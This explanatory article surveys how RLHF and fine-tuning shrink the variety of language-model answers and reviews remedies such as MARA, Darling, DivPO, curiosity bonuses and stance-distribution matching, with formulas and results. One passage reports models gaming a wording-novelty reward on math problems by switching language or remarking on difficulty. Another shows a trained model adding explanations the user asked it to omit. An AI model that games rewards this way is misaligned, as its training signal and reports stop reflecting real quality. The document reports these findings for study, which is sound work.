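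When a model writes a list, its earlier answers are in its context, so it can avoid repeating them. This helps someone who wants five ideas, but it helps less if a thousand people each ask for a list and use the first item, because those first items may be similar. An application that shows one answer per user should therefore choose from the list at random, for instance by weighting each item by its stated probability.

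According to the paper's abstract, the method preserves factual accuracy and safety. On questions with many correct answers, such as "Name a US state", nearly all the answers were still correct. The standard version somewhat lowered writing quality, as judged by another model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, though the drop was smaller in larger models. More elaborate versions, which had the model reason first or spread the request over several turns, improved quality in the larger models. Those models also gained 1.5 to 2 times as much variety as smaller ones from the same companies. This is a good sign for newer models, although the ones tested date from 2025 or earlier.

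In an independent check, Jang and colleagues measured error as total variation distance, the share of probability that would have to move to turn one distribution into another. On five simple target distributions, GPT-4o's error was 0.52 when it gave one answer at a time. Warning it about its bias or having it reason step by step left the error at 0.43 or more. Asking it to describe the distribution in a single reply cut the error to 0.03, but that is a weak test because the researchers had stated the targets and the model could repeat them.

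Jang and colleagues' test on 100 Pew survey questions is more informative, because GPT-4o had to estimate the distribution itself. When it answered as 100 different people, the error was 0.46. Asking once for the distribution of answers reduced the error to 0.22, and Verbalized Sampling did about as well. For applications that need a separate answer from each simulated person, they suggest varying the option order and question wording between calls, which reduced the error by 21 per cent at no extra cost. However, variety from shuffled options does not represent differences of opinion between the simulated people.

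Other methods also change what the model works from. *SimpleStrat* uses stratified sampling, which divides the possible answers into groups and draws from each. On one set of questions, it covered up to five times as many valid answers. *Language of Thought Shapes Output Diversity in Large Language Models* (2026) had models think in different languages before answering. At temperature 1, this gave about as much variety as thinking in English at temperature 2. *Inducing Sustained Creativity LLM* steers generation towards less familiar material and includes examples from GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3.

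Wu and colleagues found that Llama-2-chat praised nearly every book. They concluded that simple changes to the sampling or the prompt did not restore enough variety, and that the solution was probably to change the training.

### Raising the reward of rare good answers

Under the standard RLHF objective, two equally good answers keep the odds they had in the reference model. GX-Chen and colleagues correct this with Mode Anchored Reward Augmentation (MARA), which changes the rewards in each batch of training answers:

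1. The algorithm finds the answers whose reward R is at least a threshold τ.
2. Among these good answers, it takes the one that the reference model finds most probable as the anchor, z.
3. It gives each good answer y a new reward, leaves the other rewards alone, and continues with ordinary reinforcement learning.

The new reward is

$$\bar R(y)=R(z)+\beta\log\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(z)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)}$$

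Suppose coffee and tea both earn a reward of 1, and the reference model says coffee 90 per cent of the time and tea 10 per cent. Coffee is the anchor and keeps its reward. At β = 0.1, tea's reward rises to 1 + 0.1 × log 9, or about 1.22. In the RLHF solution, the extra 0.22 multiplies tea's probability relative to coffee's by exp(0.22/0.1) ≈ 9, which cancels the reference model's 9-to-1 preference for coffee. The best model then says each half the time.

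The result depends heavily on the threshold. Coffee and tea end up equally likely if both clear it, even when one had a higher reward, but tea gets no help if only coffee clears it. MARA also equalises the probabilities of individual texts rather than ideas, so an idea that the model can express in a thousand good ways gets a thousand times the probability of one with a single good wording. The bonus is largest for the least probable text, so MARA could make the model's answers worse if the reward model scores strange answers too highly.

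GX-Chen and colleagues first tried MARA on the task of outputting 1 or 2, where almost every ordinary run had ended up producing only one of the numbers. Many MARA runs produced both numbers about equally often while still learning the required format.

The results for Qwen3-1.7B on creative questions were less clear. The team tested a version of MARA for each direction of the KL penalty:

| Model | Functionally distinct answers | Embedding distance | Score from a separate reward model |
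|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 4.01 | 0.220 | 1.17 |
| Ordinary training (RLOO) | 3.88 | 0.192 | 1.28 |
| MARA, reverse KL | 4.14 | 0.186 | 1.45 |
| MARA, forward KL | 4.62 | 0.193 | 1.60 |

The researchers added MARA to RLOO, a reinforcement-learning algorithm. The counts of distinct answers have standard errors of about 0.25, so only the forward version of MARA shows a fairly convincing gain over RLOO alone. Neither version restored embedding distance. Quality did not decline, at least as measured by the reward model.

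The team also tried MARA on models that design drug molecules. The average number of different high-scoring molecules rose by 4 to 12 per cent, but broader measures of chemical variety changed little. On their project page, GX-Chen and colleagues describe MARA as improving diversity with no loss in quality. Most of these results fit that description, but the language models were tiny by current standards.

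Sinha and colleagues propose dividing each answer's reward by the model's current probability of giving it. This removes the advantage that common answers gain by appearing more often in training. In principle, the model then gives answers in proportion to their rewards, so two answers with rewards of 3 and 1 would appear 75 and 25 per cent of the time. Developers no longer need a KL penalty to prevent collapse, though they can still add one to keep the model close to the reference model.

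### Rewarding answers for being good and different

MARA favours answers that the reference model finds improbable, whether or not they contain a new idea. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations*, instead reward an answer for differing in meaning from the others in its batch. In their method, Darling, the model writes eight answers to a prompt and a classifier groups those that say the same thing. The diversity of answer yᵢ is the share of the other answers that fall outside its group, and training uses

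$$r_{\text{Darling}}(x,y_i)=r(x,y_i)\times\mathrm{Div}(y_i)$$

with diversity scaled to lie between 0 and 1. Suppose a model writes four jokes about programming and two make the same pun on "bug". Each of those two differs from two of the other three jokes, so its diversity is 2/3. The other jokes each score 1. A bug joke with a quality of 0.9 then earns 0.6, less than a different joke with a quality of 0.7.

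Multiplying has a drawback when the score comes from a Bradley–Terry reward model, because the zero point is arbitrary. Adding 10 to every score would leave ordinary RLHF unchanged, but with multiplication the bug joke would earn about 7.3 and the other joke 10.7, so diversity would matter far more than quality. If the scores were negative, repeated answers would earn more than distinct ones.

Li and colleagues trained two of Meta's Llama assistants on 10,000 real user requests. The table gives the number of different answers on NoveltyBench and the win rate on AlpacaEval, where GPT-4o compares answers and corrects for length:

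| Training | 8B: different answers | 8B: win rate | 70B: different answers | 70B: win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond the original assistant | 5.28 | 31.9% | 2.95 | 44.6% |
| Quality reward only (GRPO) | 2.08 | 48.7% | 2.31 | 73.3% |
| Higher reward for improbable answers | 3.53 | 45.6% | 3.15 | 69.5% |
| Darling | 5.49 | 55.2% | 4.26 | 80.4% |

Darling preserved the smaller model's variety, increased the larger one's, and had the highest win rates. Rewarding improbable answers also preserved some variety but lowered quality.

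Two things complicate this comparison. The classifier used in training learned from the same human labels as NoveltyBench's classifier, so the benchmark measures almost exactly what the training rewarded. Darling also omits the step in standard GRPO that divides reward differences within a batch by their standard deviation, which magnifies trivial differences between similar answers. Removing that step from ordinary GRPO raised the 8B model's win rate to 52.6 per cent, closing about 60 per cent of the gap with Darling, but only increased the number of different answers from 2.08 to 2.28. Adding the diversity reward but keeping the step gave 3.35 different answers, and making both changes gave 5.49.

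Darling did not improve performance everywhere. On a set of hard prompts, its win rate was 31.1 per cent, compared with 33.9 per cent for GRPO, a difference that could be due to chance. In one published example, a user shopping for a leather wallet asks for a single website and no explanation. The original 70B model answers "Amazon" four times. After Darling training, it suggests Fossil once, Coach once and Bellroy twice, but adds the explanations the user asked it to leave out.

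Measuring diversity by wording worked less well. When Li and colleagues rewarded runs of four tokens that appeared in no other answer, the 8B model gave only 3.59 different answers. On mathematics problems, models exploited this reward by switching to another language or commenting on how hard the problem was.

However, Darling improved accuracy as well as variety when it used a classifier for mathematical solutions. On four sets of competition problems, the chance of solving a problem in one attempt was 3.5 percentage points higher than with GRPO for a 4-billion-parameter model and 1.9 points higher for a 14-billion-parameter one. The chance of at least one correct answer in 128 attempts was 7.6 points higher for the smaller model and 10.2 points higher for the larger one. Trying different approaches during training probably helped the models find better ones.

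### Rewarding curiosity

*Curiosity-Driven Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Sun, Chai and colleagues, 2025) adds a bonus for each surprising token instead of comparing whole answers. A small network predicts the language model's next internal state from its current state and the token it has chosen. The bonus is the prediction error multiplied by a weight. It shrinks as the network processes more similar text and its predictions improve. The language model gets no bonus for choosing its most probable token.

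The team tested four models with one to seven billion parameters on Reddit summaries. The curiosity bonus recovered 13 to 55 per cent of the variety in wording (measured by EAD) that RLHF had removed, but only 6 to 18 per cent of the variety in content (measured by embedding distance). The reward model scored summaries from models trained with the bonus at least as highly as those from ordinary RLHF. However, the team had used the same reward model in training, so these scores cannot rule out over-optimisation.

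The bonus worked better on general instructions with Gemma-2B, where it recovered 40 per cent of the lost embedding distance and raised EAD slightly above the SFT model's.

### Choosing different preference pairs

Developers can make a similar change without reinforcement learning by choosing different answers for DPO to compare. In diverse preference optimisation (DivPO), which Lanchantin and others proposed in 2025, the model writes a pool of answers and a reward model separates the good from the bad. The model is then trained to prefer the most unusual good answer to a common bad one.

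Suppose a pool of drink suggestions contains four good answers, three for coffee and one for mint tea, and several bad ones, mostly for the same sugary cola. DivPO trains the model to prefer mint tea, the rarest good answer, over cola, the most common bad one. A standard method that always prefers the highest-scoring answer might choose coffee on prompt after prompt, even if mint tea scored almost as well.

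Li and colleagues also tested DivPO on the 8-billion-parameter Llama. The model gave 4.34 different answers with a win rate of 43.5 per cent after DivPO, compared with 2.08 answers and 48.7 per cent after GRPO. DivPO kept most of the original variety but improved quality less than GRPO did. The test was only partly independent, because three members of the team had helped develop DivPO. It also didn't compare DivPO with ordinary DPO, so it doesn't show how much of the benefit came from choosing unusual answers.

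### Separating the two parts of the KL penalty

According to Li and colleagues, Slocum and others (2025) blame the KL penalty for lost diversity and separate its two parts, the bonus for entropy and the bonus for answers that the reference model finds probable. With weights β_H for entropy and β_ref for closeness to the reference, the objective becomes

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[r(y)]+\beta_H H(\pi)+\beta_{\mathrm{ref}}\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[\log\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)]$$

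where H is entropy. By the same algebra as for standard RLHF, the best model is

$$\pi^*(y)\propto\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)^{\beta_{\mathrm{ref}}/\beta_H}\,e^{r(y)/\beta_H}$$

Setting β_H and β_ref equal gives the usual solution. Setting them separately helps when no single β could match the raters on two prompts at once. For example, let β_H = 1 and β_ref = 0.1. If the reference model is evenly split between coffee and tea and 60 per cent of raters prefer coffee, the trained model outputs coffee 60 per cent of the time. If the reference model outputs coffee 99 per cent of the time and 90 per cent of raters prefer tea, the trained model outputs tea 85 per cent of the time.

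However, raising the reference probabilities to the power 0.1 is the same as sampling whole answers from the reference model at temperature 10. A meaningless string that the reference model would produce once in 10³⁰ tries gets a factor of 10⁻³ before the reward is counted. There are vast numbers of such strings, and the reward model would have to give all of them very low scores. Developers would probably have to keep the two weights much closer together, which would recover less variety.

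### Setting how often each view appears

Dierking and colleagues let developers set the mix of views directly. For a given prompt, let q be the target mix and p_π the mix in the model's answers. Their objective adds a penalty, with weight λ, for the difference between the two:

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[r(y)]-\beta D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})-\lambda D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p_\pi\,\|\,q)$$

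They prove that the best model changes only how often each view appears. Among answers that express the same view, the relative probabilities stay as ordinary RLHF would have left them. The share of view s becomes

$$p^*(s)\propto p_{\mathrm{RLHF}}(s)^{1-\alpha}\,q(s)^{\alpha},\qquad\alpha=\frac{\lambda}{\beta+\lambda}$$

If a reference model chooses coffee half the time and raters prefer coffee 60 to 40, ordinary RLHF at β = 0.1 raises coffee's share to 98.3 per cent. With a 60 to 40 target, the share falls to 90 per cent at λ = 0.1 and 68 per cent at λ = 0.9.

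As β shrinks, tea's share would approach zero under ordinary RLHF, but the added penalty keeps it above zero if λ is fixed. The share may still be small. At λ = 0.1, tea would end up at about 1 per cent, compared with its target of 40 per cent.

In the practical version, stance-distribution matching, the developer chooses a scale between two opposing views on an issue and a target distribution along it. One judge model identifies the prompts that involve the issue, and another rates the stance of the trained model's answers. Estimating a separate distribution for every prompt would take too many samples, so the method pools the ratings from all relevant prompts and compares them with the target.

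If the target is pooled across prompts, a model could meet a 50 to 50 split overall by always favouring hierarchy on questions about schools and always favouring equality on questions about offices. It would have across-input diversity but little per-input diversity. Dierking and colleagues argue that matching the mix across prompts is the more natural goal, because users do not need an assistant to change its stance whenever they repeat a question. But a person who asks only about schools would always get the view that favours hierarchy.

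In a preliminary test in two settings, Dierking and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model to favour one side of one cultural value while keeping a target mix on another. The rewarded side came to dominate as intended, and the other value moved closer to its target. They have not yet tested whether the method preserves steerability, and they suggest combining it with the recognition training that restored steerability in their earlier experiments.

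### Recording disagreement among raters

All these methods can start from a reward model that gives each answer one score. In distributional preference learning, which Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell proposed in 2024, the reward model instead represents disagreement by predicting a range of possible scores for each answer. A drink that everybody likes moderately might have the same average score as one that half the raters love and half hate, but the second would have a much wider range.

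A wider range can help preserve variety only if training uses it, for example to identify questions that need a target mix. If training still maximises the average score, it leads to the same model as before.

Developers also need data that can show whether raters' tastes differ, which a 60 to 40 split among anonymous raters cannot do. Repeated judgements from the same people would show this, and patterns across many related comparisons might.

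### Training on more varied examples

SFT sometimes causes most of the loss of variety, so better examples may help more than a better reward. In Olmo 3, a second round of SFT on different data restored some of the variety that the first round had removed.

Developers can look for repetition in the training examples. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) describes how models overuse certain names, such as Elara in Gemma's stories and Elias in those of other models. It cites work by Hamilton and Mimno, who traced a pattern involving Elias and a lighthouse to 3,053 stories in one open model's fine-tuning data. Developers could replace or remove such stories. Retraining the model without them would show whether they were the main cause or whether the model would start overusing another name.

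An experiment by Zhang and colleagues suggests that varied training examples can also improve accuracy. They had GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash write 1,000 competition mathematics questions with each of several prompting methods, and another model supplied the solutions. They then fine-tuned three small models on each set. Average accuracy on three standard tests was 32.8 per cent before fine-tuning. It fell to 30.6 per cent with questions from ordinary prompts but rose to 37.5 per cent with questions from the best version of Verbalized Sampling. The experiment did not measure whether the fine-tuned models' own answers were more varied.

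A cruder option is to keep only part of the change that fine-tuning made to a model's weights. Jang and colleagues added different fractions of that change to the base model. Qwen2.5's error in matching target distributions was 0.20 with none of the change, 0.46 with all of it, and 0.52 with 125 per cent of it. Keeping only part of the change would probably make the assistant less useful.

### Who decides the mix?

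Suppose the base model, which also serves as the reference, says coffee 90 per cent of the time, and raters prefer coffee 60 to 40. At β = 0.1, the formulas give very different results:

| Method | Coffee | What sets the mix |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary RLHF | 99.8% | The raters' majority, reinforced by the base model |
| Verbalized Sampling, if it recovers the base model's mix | 90% | The text the base model learned from |
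| Separate KL weights (β_H = 1, β_ref = 0.1) | 65% | Mostly the raters |
| Stance-distribution matching, if it meets a 60 to 40 target exactly | 60% | The developer |
| MARA, if both answers clear the threshold | 50% | Equal shares for every good answer |

The best result depends on the task. Equal shares suit a die roll or a request for gift ideas, but not a simulated survey, where the model should give each answer as often as people do.

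The mix of answers in training text can also be a poor guide to what people think. When Zhang and colleagues asked Claude 4 Sonnet to name US states and give a probability for each, the probabilities closely matched how often each state appeared in a large collection of web text. That is harmless for states, but the people who write most about a political question may not represent the public.

If a developer publishes an explicit target, such as the one used in stance-distribution matching, outsiders can examine and criticise it. But the target also gives the developer direct control over how often millions of people encounter each view, and someone must decide which questions should get a mix of answers at all. A 50 to 50 target would be reasonable for whether to plan a holiday in detail or leave it open, but not for whether vaccines cause autism.

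Verbalized Sampling leaves more of the choice to users when they see the whole list of responses. Someone who asks for five gift ideas can pick something other than scented candles, and the developer doesn't have to decide how often the model should suggest candles.
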